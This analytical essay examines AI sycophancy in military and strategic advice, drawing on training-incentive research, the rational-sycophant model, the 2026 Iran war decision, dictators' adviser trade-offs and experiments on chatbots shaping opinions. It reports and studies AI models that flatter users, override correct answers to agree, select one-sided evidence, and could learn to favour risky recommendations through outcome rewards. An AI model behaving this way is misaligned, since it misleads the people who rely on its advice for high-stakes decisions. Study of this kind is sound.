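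The Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025), a summary of work by Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law, traces sycophancy partly to these ratings, because users and evaluators give higher marks to answers that match their own beliefs. The text models first learn from also contributes, since ordinary human language tends to affirm and to avoid confrontation. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of the training method, adds that assuming the user is right can look helpful. It cites tests in which models became much worse at simple arithmetic after a user stated that 1 + 1 = 956,446.

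The incentive to agree is strongest where raters cannot check the facts. Suppose raters compare an accurate answer with an agreeable one, and choose the accurate answer if they can verify it and the agreeable one otherwise. They might be able to verify 90% of answers about arithmetic, so training would favour accuracy. They might verify only 30% of answers about a foreign government's resolve, the kind of question that matters most before a war. The agreeable answer would then win 70% of those comparisons, and training would favour agreement.

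李 (2026), in *AI越“懂你”，我们越要保持清醒*, a commentary for the Chinese Communist Party's *People's Daily*, describes a study in which an Oxford team gave five leading models extra training to make them sound warmer. Error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks that included general knowledge, fact-checking and medical questions. The warmer models were also about 40% more likely to agree with a false claim, particularly when the user expressed sadness or offered a mistaken view. The study did not test military advice, but it suggests that a ministry asking its supplier for a more pleasant assistant could receive a less accurate one.

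A model can give a sycophantic answer even when it has the right one. *When the market asks no price*, an article on the psychological effects of chatbots, describes a finding by Shiromani and colleagues that models represented the correct answer internally but overrode it to agree with the user. It also describes a study by Christophe and colleagues in which models built for step-by-step reasoning rationalised users' incorrect suggestions. If these findings hold, greater ability will not remove the problem by itself, and a model that reasons better could write a more convincing defence of a minister's mistake.

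Commercial pressure may help to preserve sycophancy, because people trusted and preferred sycophantic models in the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Developers sometimes act against it, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a flattering version of ChatGPT (Stewart, Linford and Ronald, 2025, *OpenAI pulls ‘annoying’ and ‘sycophantic’ ChatGPT version*). But a public product has millions of users who may notice such a fault, while a classified adviser might have a few hundred, many of them working on the same plan and hoping for the same answer.

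### Sycophancy in military assistants

*Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) applies this analysis to software that helps armed forces with targeting and planning. The Asser Institute gives the example of an officer who hopes to hear that a military objective is clear of civilians. The assistant confirms it, although a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing. The Dutch army is among the forces developing language models for wartime use, and its model is called DefGPT.

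Kwik expects sycophantic answers to aggravate users' cognitive biases in the short term, and the organisation to trust the system too much in the longer term. This could happen, for example, if officers judge the assistant by how often it seems right to them, because every agreeable answer would then improve its reputation. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) cites Wharton researchers who call it "cognitive surrender" when people rely on an AI's judgement even when they know it is wrong.

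Kwik presents this as a theory about military users. Experiments on civilians point in different directions. Batista and Griffiths (2026) reported the Princeton finding about misplaced confidence in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. But in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann found that a measurably sycophantic model still moved people away from their initial leanings on average.

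If Kwik is right, the danger should be greater when AI advises a cabinet than when it advises officers on the battlefield. An officer who doubts what the assistant says about a building can sometimes send a drone to look, but a cabinet told that a foreign government is about to fall has no comparable way to check.

The *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army, published a similar warning on 9 June 2026. It called AI sycophancy a "severe threat", according to Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. Like Kwik, the newspaper blamed training algorithms and human feedback. It said that models could reinforce users' prejudices, creating "information cocoons", and could distort assessments and ignore alternatives to validate choices already made. It argued that tactical and strategic miscalculations will become more likely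 as armed forces bring generative AI into command, intelligence assessment and wargaming.

So people outside the West share the worry. The article is also weak evidence against Farrell and colleagues' expectation that biases of this sort will stay largely invisible inside an autocracy. But it is politically safer for a military newspaper to criticise an algorithm than officers who tell Xi what the leadership wants to hear. A model that had stopped flattering its users would still depend on those officers' reports. Beijing says that, as a safeguard, humans will keep making the decisions on the battlefield, but Lim (2026) suggests in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that the military may no longer be able to keep that promise.

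In *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* (2026), Srivatsan, a retired Indian naval commander, combines sycophancy with the older problem of distorted data. In Srivatsan's account, planners build their assumptions into a system, for example that an adversary will behave as it did before. The system then trains on historical records that reflect the same assumptions. It can still generate unlikely scenarios, but it gives them low confidence scores, so they end up in annexes or drop out of the briefing. Commanders in a hurry accept whatever agrees with doctrine because only disagreement requires a justification, and each acceptance makes the original assumption harder to change.

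A briefing could plausibly hide the risk of disaster this way without anyone lying. A list ordered by likelihood puts a 60% chance of a minor setback above a 10% chance of a regional war, although the war should usually weigh more in the decision. But Srivatsan's evidence that this happened in the war with Iran is weak. Srivatsan asserts that AI tools marked the escalation Iran chose as improbable, partly because they aligned with commanders' preferences. As of March, however, the American command had not named its tools, so outsiders had little way of knowing what any of them predicted. A simpler explanation, from Brenner's account, is that the president was already certain.

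### Rational sycophants

The advisers described so far give bad advice because it pleases someone. In *Rational sycophants and catastrophic risks* (2026), published in PNAS, Axelrod and Page show that a leader can get dangerous advice even when rewarding advisers for good results. They define a rational sycophant as an adviser who supports an action that he or she expects to do harm. The adviser can benefit from doing this even when the reward for good advice equals the punishment for bad advice.

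The model needs a particular kind of gamble, in which the median outcome is positive but the mean is negative. Most attempts succeed, and a few go so badly that the losses exceed all the gains. A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect:

| Outcome | Probability | Effect on the state | Effect on an adviser who said "go" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 80% | +1 | +1 |
| Disaster | 20% | −10 | −1 |
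| Average | | −1.2 | +0.6 |

For the state, the average outcome is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, but the median is +1 because 80% of such decisions succeed. The adviser's average is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, because the leader's reward depends on whether the venture succeeded, not on the size of the loss.

With these payoffs, the adviser gains from saying "go" whenever success is more likely than not, but the state gains only if the chance of success is above 10/11, or about 91%. A self-interested adviser will therefore support plans with a 50% to 91% chance of success, which the state should reject. To align the adviser's incentives with the state's, the leader would have to punish a disaster ten times as heavily as they reward a success, which is hard because an adviser can lose the job only once.

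Leaders may not discover the problem from experience. An adviser who says "go" to three such gambles, each with an 80% chance of success, has about a 51% chance of being right every time (0.8³). If all three succeed, a colleague who correctly opposed them will look timid and wrong. Axelrod and Page stress that when disasters are rare and extreme, a single result reveals little about the underlying risk. A leader may therefore be unable to tell a rational sycophant from a wise counsellor, and may give the sycophant more influence.

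Some of the thinking behind overexpansion fits this pattern. A government that believes its rival is weaker than it looks may threaten it successfully several times before one threat starts a major war. Each success makes the belief look more justified and helps the career of whoever recommended the threat. According to the Ford School, the study lists the Vietnam War and the *Challenger* launch among the decisions that sycophantic advice may partly explain.

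The model does not show how many real decisions follow this pattern. In the model, advisers also have no reason to support a plan that will probably fail, since they would expect to be punished for it. When advisers backed a war that was hopeless from the start, sincere belief or ordinary flattery explains their support better.

### Whether an AI model would learn the same habit

Axelrod and Page studied human advisers, so extending their result to AI is an inference. A language model has no career to advance, but training has a comparable effect because it makes rewarded answers more common. Suppose a developer trains an adviser on past decisions, adding a point when its recommendation turned out well and subtracting one when it turned out badly. In the example above, "go" would earn 0.6 points on average, so training would favour it. This could happen without the model expecting harm or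 concealing anything.

A developer could make the penalty match the loss. If a disaster carried a ten-point penalty, "go" would average −1.2, and training would discourage it. This repair fails if the developer caps large penalties to keep training stable, and it can also fail if the data contain no disasters. For example, a gamble that gains 1 point 98% of the time and loses 100 points otherwise averages −1.02, but there is about a 36% chance that a set of 50 past cases contains no disaster. A model trained on a set without disasters would learn only from successes. Major wars are rare, so this problem is hard to solve by collecting more cases.

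Ordinary sycophancy is probably the more immediate danger, since raters usually have to judge advice about war long before anyone knows how the war would end. But an agency could reproduce the pattern Axelrod and Page describe without training a model on outcomes. If it tried several AI advisers and renewed the contract of whichever had the best record after three operations, it would often keep the one that always recommended going ahead.

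The risk depends largely on what the agency rewards. Axelrod and Page recommend judging human advisers by the depth and coherence of their advice instead of by results. A developer could score an AI adviser on the probabilities it gives, without asking it for a recommendation. With a suitable scoring rule, the model would do best over many cases by accurately reporting the 20% chance of disaster. The cabinet would still have to decide whether to accept that risk, and a leader who wanted the war could read the same forecast as an 80% chance of success.

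## The view that rulers' incentives matter more than the quality of advice

Some people doubt that advice matters much, because leaders sometimes order an attack even when they know it has a 20% chance of disaster. On their view, overreach persists because someone gains from it, or because a ruler has already chosen it and is looking for permission. If they are right, better analysis from an AI would change little. Worse analysis would also change little, since a ruler who overrules honest advisers has little need for an AI that agrees with him.

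A leader who wants permission for a war has a different motive from Snyder's leaders who gain from a myth and depend on it politically. The leader who wants permission may sincerely believe in the war and discount anyone who doubts it.

### Betts on why leaders dismiss good estimates

*Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) argued that governments cannot prevent strategic intelligence failures by reorganising their intelligence agencies. Richard Betts, an American political scientist who had briefly been a junior National Security Council staffer, thought the worst failures came mainly from leaders' psychology. Analysts had usually identified the relevant facts, but leaders "often hear but dismiss correct estimates". He therefore held that intelligence failure cannot be separated from policy failure.

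Several of the examples in Betts's notes come from the Vietnam War. In October 1964 George Ball, a senior State Department official, wrote a long memorandum against escalation, which President Johnson rejected. The CIA had criticised the results of bombing in the region even before the Tonkin Gulf crisis that August. It also produced some reports that were more hopeful, and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, pointed one out to Johnson in June 1965. When an agency issues both kinds of report, officials can choose which to pass on.

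Advisers can also lose influence before their warnings prove right. In May 1973, Israel's military chief, David Elazar, rated the danger of an Arab attack higher than his intelligence officers did. No attack came, and Elazar lost credibility. He could no longer argue effectively against the same officers by October, when Egypt and Syria did attack. An AI adviser that warned of a 20% chance of disaster could lose credibility in the same way if the disaster didn't happen.

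Betts had little faith in the usual remedies, including devil's advocates and formal debate between advisers. Some took more time than leaders had, and Betts recalled being unable to read all the relevant intelligence even as a junior staff member. AI could ease this shortage of time by condensing the reports. Betts also objected that giving every side in a dispute equal resources strengthens mistaken arguments along with sound ones, and that a leader who is not an expert has trouble judging between experts who disagree. Both problems would remain if each ministry had its own AI.

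### The decision to attack Iran

The American decision to attack Iran in February 2026 is unusually well documented. The fullest account, The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), comes from New York Times reporting for a book. On 11 February the Israeli prime minister, Binyamin Netanyahu, told President Trump that a joint campaign could destroy Iran's missile programme within weeks. He argued that Iran would be too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz and that heavy bombing could help the opposition overthrow the government.

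American analysts assessed this pitch overnight and divided it into four aims. They judged two achievable: killing Iran's supreme leader and crippling the country's capacity to threaten its neighbours. They considered the other two, a popular uprising and a new secular government, detached from reality. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, called the regime-change scenarios "farcical", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio agreed in cruder terms. General Dan Caine, the president's top military adviser, warned that a major campaign would run down American stocks of interceptor missiles and that Iran might block the strait. Trump assumed that Iran would give in before blocking it, and the attack began on 28 February.

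*When Warning Loses to Permission*, an essay in the online law and security policy journal Just Security, calls this "permission capture": sound intelligence reaches the president, who instead follows whoever makes action sound easy. The essay distinguishes this from groupthink because Trump's advisers did not all come to agree with Netanyahu. Permission capture only required enough encouragement to make dissent sound like caution, and caution sound like weakness. During the war, the Pentagon announced successes daily while leaked assessments said Iran could still do considerable damage.

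A more forgiving interpretation is that Trump faced conflicting assessments and made a defensible judgement that turned out badly. Just Security rejects this because most senior security officials dismissed regime change without hedging. But Trump had told his advisers that regime change would be "their problem". His decision did not depend on it, and his own analysts had said yes to the two aims he did care about.

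His advisers also made it easy for him to hear what he wanted. Caine said repeatedly that his role was to present options and risks, and he never told the president the war was a bad idea. He might warn about one part of the operation, then remark that the United States had a practically unlimited supply of cheap precision bombs. Trump seemed to think the second point cancelled out the first. The Nightly's *All the President's men* reports that few people in the inner circle opposed military action. Even Vice-President Vance, the strongest sceptic, argued that if the United States was going to strike, it should "go big and go fast".

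Better analysis had more to contribute here than Just Security allows. A memorandum formally ended the war on 15 June, according to Caffier (2026), in *Using Grok to Bomb Iran and the Twisted Dream of Causing Death*. Yet in late November Iran was still striking American forces in the region, and the strait was effectively under blockade, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. So the United States has not achieved the second of the aims that its analysts thought achievable. The analysts may have been right about what was possible and made no other errors, but a more pessimistic estimate of what Iran could do after weeks of bombing would have contradicted the part of the plan that Trump relied on.

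These accounts rely on anonymous officials, many of whom had reason to want to be remembered as sceptics once the war was going badly. Ynet's *The good, the bad and the Cuban*, an Israeli opinion piece, repeats speculation in Washington that Vance was behind the New York Times version. The warnings about interceptors and the strait were probably real, but it is harder to know how forcefully anyone delivered them.

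The incentives argument requires that Trump stood to gain from the war, and it is not obvious that he did. He hoped to be the president who removed Iran's clerical rulers, and Iran had plotted to kill him. But his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had worried about petrol prices before the midterm elections, and in November Trump himself acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to Republican defeats. When the commentator Tucker Carlson asked how he knew that things would be all right, Trump answered, "Because it always is." He looks more like a confident believer than a cynic protecting his position, who might have listened to Wiles.

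That confidence had some basis in experience. Iran had reacted weakly when the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and in January 2026 American commandos had captured Venezuela's president without losing anyone. Axelrod and Page's model would predict a run of successes like this before a disaster.

Trump did listen to a warning in May, when he put off a new strike partly because several Gulf leaders feared that Iran would retaliate against their oil facilities, according to Axios' *Trump held meeting on Iran war plans after pausing attack* (2026). By then Iran had shown what it could do, which it had not when analysts gave their warning in February. The May warning also came from allied rulers whose own property was at risk, unlike the analysts'. This is only one episode, but it suggests that who gives a warning, and when, can matter more than how well they argue it.

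### The claim that AI flattery caused the war

Three weeks into the war, a website called House of Saud published an article titled *Was the Iran War caused by AI psychosis?* It said that AI simulations had predicted a rapid collapse of the Iranian regime and that logistics models had forecast that American forces would secure the Strait of Hormuz in 12 hours. It argued that planners believed victory was near-certain because developers had optimised the systems to tell powerful people what they wanted to hear. Denjin, a forum user who quoted the central paragraph, pointed out that this was a hypothesis, not a provable fact.

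The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, made a milder version of the claim in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*. The post, which he labels a "hot take", starts from a diplomat's remark that the United States had "presumably" used AI in its strategy. Marcus finds it easy to imagine senior Pentagon leaders succumbing to a sycophantic model, but gives no evidence that any of them did. One reader replied with a contrary anecdote. Just before the war, the reader had asked the Chinese model DeepSeek how likely the United States was to replace Iran's regime with one it could tolerate, and the answer was basically zero.

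Nothing publicly known about the decision indicates that AI played a part in it. In The Irish Times' account of the February meetings, the hopeful forecasts come from Netanyahu and Mossad, and the sceptical ones from American intelligence officials. Trump later said he had believed Iran was about to attack. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The calls to attack Iran were coming from inside the House* (2026) quotes him attributing this belief to what his envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and others were telling him, with no mention of AI.

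AI could still have played a role at lower levels of government. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon refused to say whether it was using Anthropic's Claude in the war. The analysts who found flaws in Netanyahu's pitch overnight may also have used a language model. If they did, it helped produce the warning that Trump overrode, which is roughly the opposite of its role in the popular story.

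AI could have encouraged the war without advising anyone. If fast targeting software made officials more confident of a short war, it would have strengthened a strategic myth. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. In July the American commander reportedly told the White House that his forces had mostly run out of targets, and the fighting had still not produced a clear victory. Feldstein's explanation is plausible, but the reporting on February links Trump's confidence to Venezuela and the earlier strikes on Iran, not to software.

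### Why dictators prefer loyal advisers to competent ones

Trump overrode competent advisers, but many dictators no longer have any. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin have tried to explain why a rational ruler would choose to go without them, first in a paper on dictators and their viziers, or chief ministers. Gehlbach, a political scientist who works on similar models, credits that paper with the first formal model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. Their *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2026) extends the idea to show how a regime can deteriorate over time.

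In their model, a ruler is sometimes vulnerable to being overthrown but cannot tell when. A cautious policy always keeps him in power, but at some loss to him. A risky policy avoids that loss but brings him down if he is vulnerable. He therefore appoints an adviser, who receives a signal about the danger. More competent advisers receive more accurate signals.

An adviser might prefer the opposition. On receiving a signal that the ruler is in danger, such an adviser can assure the ruler that he is safe and collect a reward from the ruler's successor. But if the signal was wrong, the ruler survives, discovers the lie and withholds the adviser's wage. Only a competent adviser can be sure enough of the signal to take that risk.

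As an invented example, suppose the ruler is vulnerable 20% of the time, an honest adviser earns 1, and the successor would pay a traitor 2.

| | Adviser who is right 95% of the time | Adviser who is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the danger is real, given a signal of danger | 83% | 27% |
| Average reward for hiding it | 1.65 | 0.55 |
| Reward for reporting it | 1 | 1 |
| What an adviser who prefers the opposition does | Lies | Tells the truth |

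With the weaker adviser, the ruler falls 8% of the time, because he is vulnerable 20% of the time and the adviser misses the danger in 40% of those cases. With the stronger adviser, he falls 1% of the time if the adviser is loyal and 20% of the time if the adviser secretly prefers the opposition. If more than about 37% of the capable candidates are disloyal, the ruler is safer with the weaker adviser and has good reason to choose worse advice deliberately.

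Repression makes this worse. A ruler who crushes the opposition faces fewer challenges, but if he is deposed, his successor is more likely to kill him. That gives him more reason to value loyalty, so he appoints weaker advisers and makes more mistakes. Egorov and Sonin think this is how a ruler with ministries full of trained staff can end up in an "informational bubble". His weak advisers also misjudge questions on which nobody has a reason to betray him, such as whether to invade a neighbour.

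Putin fits the description fairly well. He has relied more and more on old personal connections and has given senior posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. Before the invasion of Ukraine, he ignored military and foreign-policy experts unless they fully supported the war. That last detail fits Betts's account and the model equally well, since some competent advice evidently reached him.

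Egorov and Sonin say that their theory is about authoritarian regimes, not war, and the evidence about Putin's decision is largely anecdotal. They do cite statistical research showing that policy tends to get worse towards the end of an autocrat's rule. They also mention Francisco Franco, who brought competent reformers into Spain's government in the late 1950s, but only after repression had fallen sharply.

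### Would an AI adviser remove the trade-off?

An AI adviser with nothing to gain from the next ruler would seem to solve the dictator's problem. In the example above, its reward from the successor would drop from 2 to zero, so it would never gain by lying, and the ruler could choose the adviser that is right 95% of the time. This argument seems to be unpublished, so what follows is an inference from models of human subordinates.

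An AI that could not seize power for itself would remove the danger in the newer model that Gehlbach is developing with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the dictator's right-hand man may stage a coup and take his place. But in Egorov and Sonin's model, the adviser betrays one ruler for a better position under another, so being unable to seize power would not be enough. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) likewise connects the problem with the alternatives open to a subordinate. The people who maintain an AI have such alternatives, even though the software does not.

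These people could alter the model or its instructions so that it reported that the ruler was safe when he was in danger. If they were as likely to prefer the opposition as the viziers they replaced, and had as much to gain, the ruler would face the same risk as before. He might respond by putting a loyal but less able engineer in charge of the system, making the same trade-off between loyalty and ability that he faced with viziers. Still, a ruler can probably watch ten engineers more easily than a whole ministry, so AI might reduce the problem without removing it.

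An honest adviser would help a dictator who wants to know the truth. The rulers in Egorov and Sonin's model want to know it because they lose power when they get the policy wrong. Such a ruler might well call off a war after learning that the neighbour would fight, but a ruler who had already made up his mind would go ahead anyway.

AI advisers could also make repression more attractive to rulers. In the model, one drawback of repression is that the ruler gets bad advice, and AI might reduce that drawback. A well-informed dictator might then last longer than a badly informed one. He would make fewer blunders abroad, but he might also succeed at some conquests that a worse-informed ruler would have bungled.

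### When other people see the advice

The best reply to these arguments is that advice a president ignores can still persuade a rival, a legislator or a voter, any of whom might make a war harder to start. Snyder relied on a similar idea to explain why democracies usually correct their strategic myths. The American debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq is a hard test of this idea, because the invasion went ahead even though most of the correct advice already existed.

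In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, Kaufmann (2004) examined why debate before the Iraq war failed. The "marketplace of ideas" is the theory that open argument weeds out false claims, since voters who will bear the burden of a war have good reason to examine the case for it. In 2002 the Bush administration said that Saddam Hussein could not be deterred, was working with al-Qaeda, would soon have nuclear weapons, and already had chemical and biological ones. According to Kaufmann, people inside and outside the government had the information to debunk nearly all of these claims before the war. Public support for an invasion still rose from about 50% in August 2002 to 66% in March 2003. More than 130 members of Congress attended hearings on Iraq in the summer and autumn of 2002, and none questioned the claims about Saddam's intentions or the nuclear threat.

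Secrecy is part of the explanation. Shortly before Congress voted on the Iraq war, the administration published part of an intelligence estimate but withheld forty caveats and dissents. In one of them, the State Department's intelligence bureau said that the aluminium tubes cited as central evidence of an Iraqi nuclear weapons programme were not meant for nuclear use. The public did not see the dissents until July 2003, four months after the invasion. A government could withhold a classified AI's doubts in the same way.

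The White House also had more authority than its critics. International inspectors had a good record on Iraq, but in December 2002 Americans said by 52% to 36% that they would trust the administration over the inspectors. Sceptical Americans made up only 4% of the people quoted on Iraq in two weeks of network television news early in 2003. A correct analysis from a chatbot might have reached more people than these critics did, or people might have dismissed it as they dismissed the inspectors.

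Kaufmann gives most weight to a change in the question being debated. Until 2002 the debate was about whether the United States could contain Iraq within its region, and most experts thought it could. The administration asked instead whether Saddam might attack Americans directly. Suppose that 60 of 100 legislators oppose a war because they trust containment. If 20 of them come to think that a terrorist attack is the greater danger, 60 legislators now support the war, even though nobody has changed their mind about containment. An AI adviser that answered the original question perfectly would have made no difference to those 20. To influence them, it would have had to examine the new claim, and politicians would have had to repeat its answer at the risk of looking soft on national security.

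*Militarized Patriotism* (2007) argues that neither presidential power nor fear after the September 11 attacks explains the failure, and that a majority opposed to the war was silenced early in 2002. If so, many opponents needed political cover more than evidence. Kaufmann also warns that a single case cannot show how often such failures happen, but Cavanaugh's *From the "Red Juggernaut" to Iraqi WMD* (2007) also finds exaggerated threats in early estimates of Soviet power and in the escalation in Vietnam. A chapter from the Cato Institute suggests that growing American power makes such failures more likely by spreading the costs of expansion more thinly.

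Even so, two of Kaufmann's findings support the reply. He thinks the administration probably could not have made a persuasive case if the public and the opposition had understood how weak its evidence was. He also notes that hardly anyone challenged its assurances that the occupation would be short and cheap. On this point, the correct analysis was largely missing from the debate rather than suppressed, and a congressional committee with a competent AI could have published its own estimate of the occupation's length and cost.

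The committee would have needed time, and it had some in 2002, because the administration spent months seeking public support and a vote in Congress. In 2026 Trump's circle kept its deliberations secret to prevent leaks. The final meeting did not include the director of national intelligence or the treasury and energy secretaries, who would have to manage the disruption to oil supplies. The Treasury or the Energy Department could have asked an AI what would happen if Iran closed the strait, using little more than public information, but somebody would first have had to tell them the question was urgent.

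Opposition had more effect after the war started. The House of Representatives came within one vote of passing a war powers resolution, according to the blog MishTalk, and voters cast their ballots in November. Both came after the decision to go to war, which an adviser might have helped to prevent.

The reply is even weaker in a dictatorship. A ruler's rivals could also use an honest assessment of his plans to learn when he was about to make a dangerous mistake, which is what the disloyal vizier knows in Egorov and Sonin's model. A dictator with a good AI adviser would therefore have a strong reason to keep anyone else from reading its answers.

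## Does talking to an AI harden or soften a person's first opinion?

Officials who are only leaning towards war may be easier to influence than leaders who decided on it before asking for advice, and many of these officials now have access to a chatbot. Since 2025, several research teams have measured how talking to an AI changes ordinary people's views. The conversations softened people's first opinions in some experiments and hardened them in others. The instructions the researchers gave the model explain part of the difference, and what they compared the model with explains much of the rest.

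### Thirty decisions and a three-minute chat

In the broadest test, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited about 1,500 American adults in March 2026 and gave each of them ten of thirty decision problems that economists often study. Participants chose investments, forecast share prices, divided money with strangers and judged whether higher incomes would justify higher inflation. After reading each problem, they said which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone or first discussed the problem with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes.

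The researchers listed arguments on both sides of each problem and counted the ones the model raised. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The chats still brought people's choices closer together. Among participants who decided alone, those who leaned in opposite directions made choices about one standard deviation apart (a standard deviation measures how widely choices vary). A chat narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Only one problem, how much to pay for two bags of coffee, came close to a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction.

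Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that the chats would push people's opinions further apart. The gap instead narrowed by 0.13 standard deviations on the slightly different measure used in that survey.

One likely explanation is that people already know most of the arguments for what they want to do. Suppose an official has thought of 80% of the arguments for a plan but only 20% of those against it. If an AI raises 62 supporting arguments and 38 opposing ones, about 12 of the supporting arguments and 30 of the opposing ones will be new to the official. In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the model to help people feel confident in their leaning, and the share of supporting arguments rose to 77%. Under the same invented assumptions, about 15 new arguments would favour the plan and 18 would oppose it. This fits the result, in which the narrowing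 almost disappeared but people did not move apart.

If this explanation is right, AI will help least when a leader has already heard the objections. President Trump knew before attacking Iran that the country might close the Strait of Hormuz, so a chatbot that raised the possibility would have told him nothing new. An official surrounded by supporters of a plan could learn more from a chatbot.

The chats also made people more confident, which is good only if they are also right more often. On problems with a correct answer, the ordinary model reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The more flattering version raised confidence more and seems to have reduced errors less, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant.

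### Quarrels and political arguments

Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford found in several experiments that agreeable models do harden opinions (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*). In one, 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds. Some talked to a model that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the rest talked to one that was much less ready to take their side. Participants who had the agreeable model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger, at 62% and 28%, in another experiment in which 804 people read about someone else's conflict and answered from that person's point of view.

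The agreeable model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their perspective. Strategic myths often have the same gap, in that they misjudge how a rival will see and respond to a threat. A minister who describes a dispute with a neighbouring state to a chatbot is also giving it one side. Knowing that the adviser is a machine may not help much. In a separate experiment described by The Decoder, a technology news site, advice still influenced people who knew an AI had written it.

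Political opinions are closer to the beliefs that matter before a war. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people talked with a chatbot about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. Some chatbots were instructed to validate the participant's view and others to challenge it, while a control group talked about cats and dogs. Short conversations with the validating chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the challenging chatbots had the opposite effect. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, ordinary models with neither instruction had no effect on attitudes.

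In the third experiment, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, some chatbots offered facts about the topic while others only agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts did most to change people's attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that the balance of arguments in a chat predicted its effect on people's choices better than flattery did. Cheng and colleagues found that advice had almost the same effect on people's judgements whether it sounded warm or machine-like. A defence ministry that asked its supplier for a blunter assistant might therefore get one that sounds independent but still selects evidence in the ministry's favour.

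*Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, points the other way. British participants researched climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid policy. Those who used an ordinary chatbot came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to about the same extent as those who used a search engine. In a follow-up with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction changed beliefs any more than the ordinary model did. The results may differ from Rathje's because these participants investigated specific factual claims, whereas Rathje's discussed their own political opinions.

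### What an agreeable "yes" is worth

Probability theory gives a standard for how far an adviser's answer should move a leader. Suppose a leader thinks a war has a 60% chance of ending in a quick victory, and asks an AI adviser whether it would. The adviser is honest, and it says yes in 80% of cases where a quick victory is coming and in 20% of cases where it is not. In 100 such situations, 60 would bring a quick victory, and the adviser would say yes in 48 of those and in 8 of the other 40. Since 48 of its 56 yes answers would be right, a yes should raise the leader's belief from 60% to about 86%.

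Now suppose the adviser flatters in half of all cases, saying yes whatever the evidence. It would say yes in 54 of the 60 good cases and 24 of the 40 bad ones, so only 54 of its 78 yeses, or 69%, would be right.

| | Honest adviser | Adviser that flatters half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes when a quick victory is coming | 80% | 90% |
| Chance of a yes when it is not | 20% | 60% |
| Belief that a yes justifies | 86% | 69% |
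| Belief that a no justifies | 27% | 27% |
| How often the leader hears a no | 44% | 22% |

A "no" from the flattering adviser is as strong evidence as a "no" from the honest one, because the flatterer says no only when it is answering honestly. The leader hears it half as often from the flatterer. A leader should take even a single "no" very seriously when it comes from an adviser that nearly always agrees.

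The harm comes from treating the flatterer as honest. A leader who did so would be 86% sure of a quick victory after a yes, when that answer justified only 69%. Over the 100 situations, with 78 yeses and 22 noes, the leader's average belief in a quick victory would rise from 60% to about 73%, although a quick victory had become no more likely.

Asking again can make the error larger. Three separate yeses, each based on fresh evidence, would justify 99% confidence if they came from an honest adviser, but about 84% if they came from the flatterer. If three ministers give one model the same question and files, the second and third yeses may justify almost no extra confidence, even though the cabinet hears three advisers agree.

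### When the adviser chooses the evidence

An AI adviser usually gives reasons for its answers that a leader can check. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether checking is enough by simulating a perfectly rational user, who updates beliefs by the rules of probability but assumes that the chatbot picks its facts impartially. The user starts undecided between a true and a false claim. In each round, the user voices an opinion, usually the one that currently seems more likely, and the chatbot replies with one of two facts. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim.

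An impartial chatbot almost never made the user 99% sure of the false claim within 100 rounds. A chatbot that always flattered, and could invent facts, did so about half the time. Even when only one reply in ten was flattering, the risk was measurably higher than with an impartial chatbot. The researchers cite an estimate that leading models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time, but it comes from medical and mathematical questions and may not carry over to advice about war.

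Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth reduced the danger but did not remove it. When the user voices the false claim, an impartial chatbot replies with a fact that supports it 40% of the time. A truthful flatterer picks between two facts, and both support the truth only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so it supports the false claim with a true fact the other 64% of the time. Hearing twelve more facts for the false claim than against it is enough to make this user 99% sure of it.

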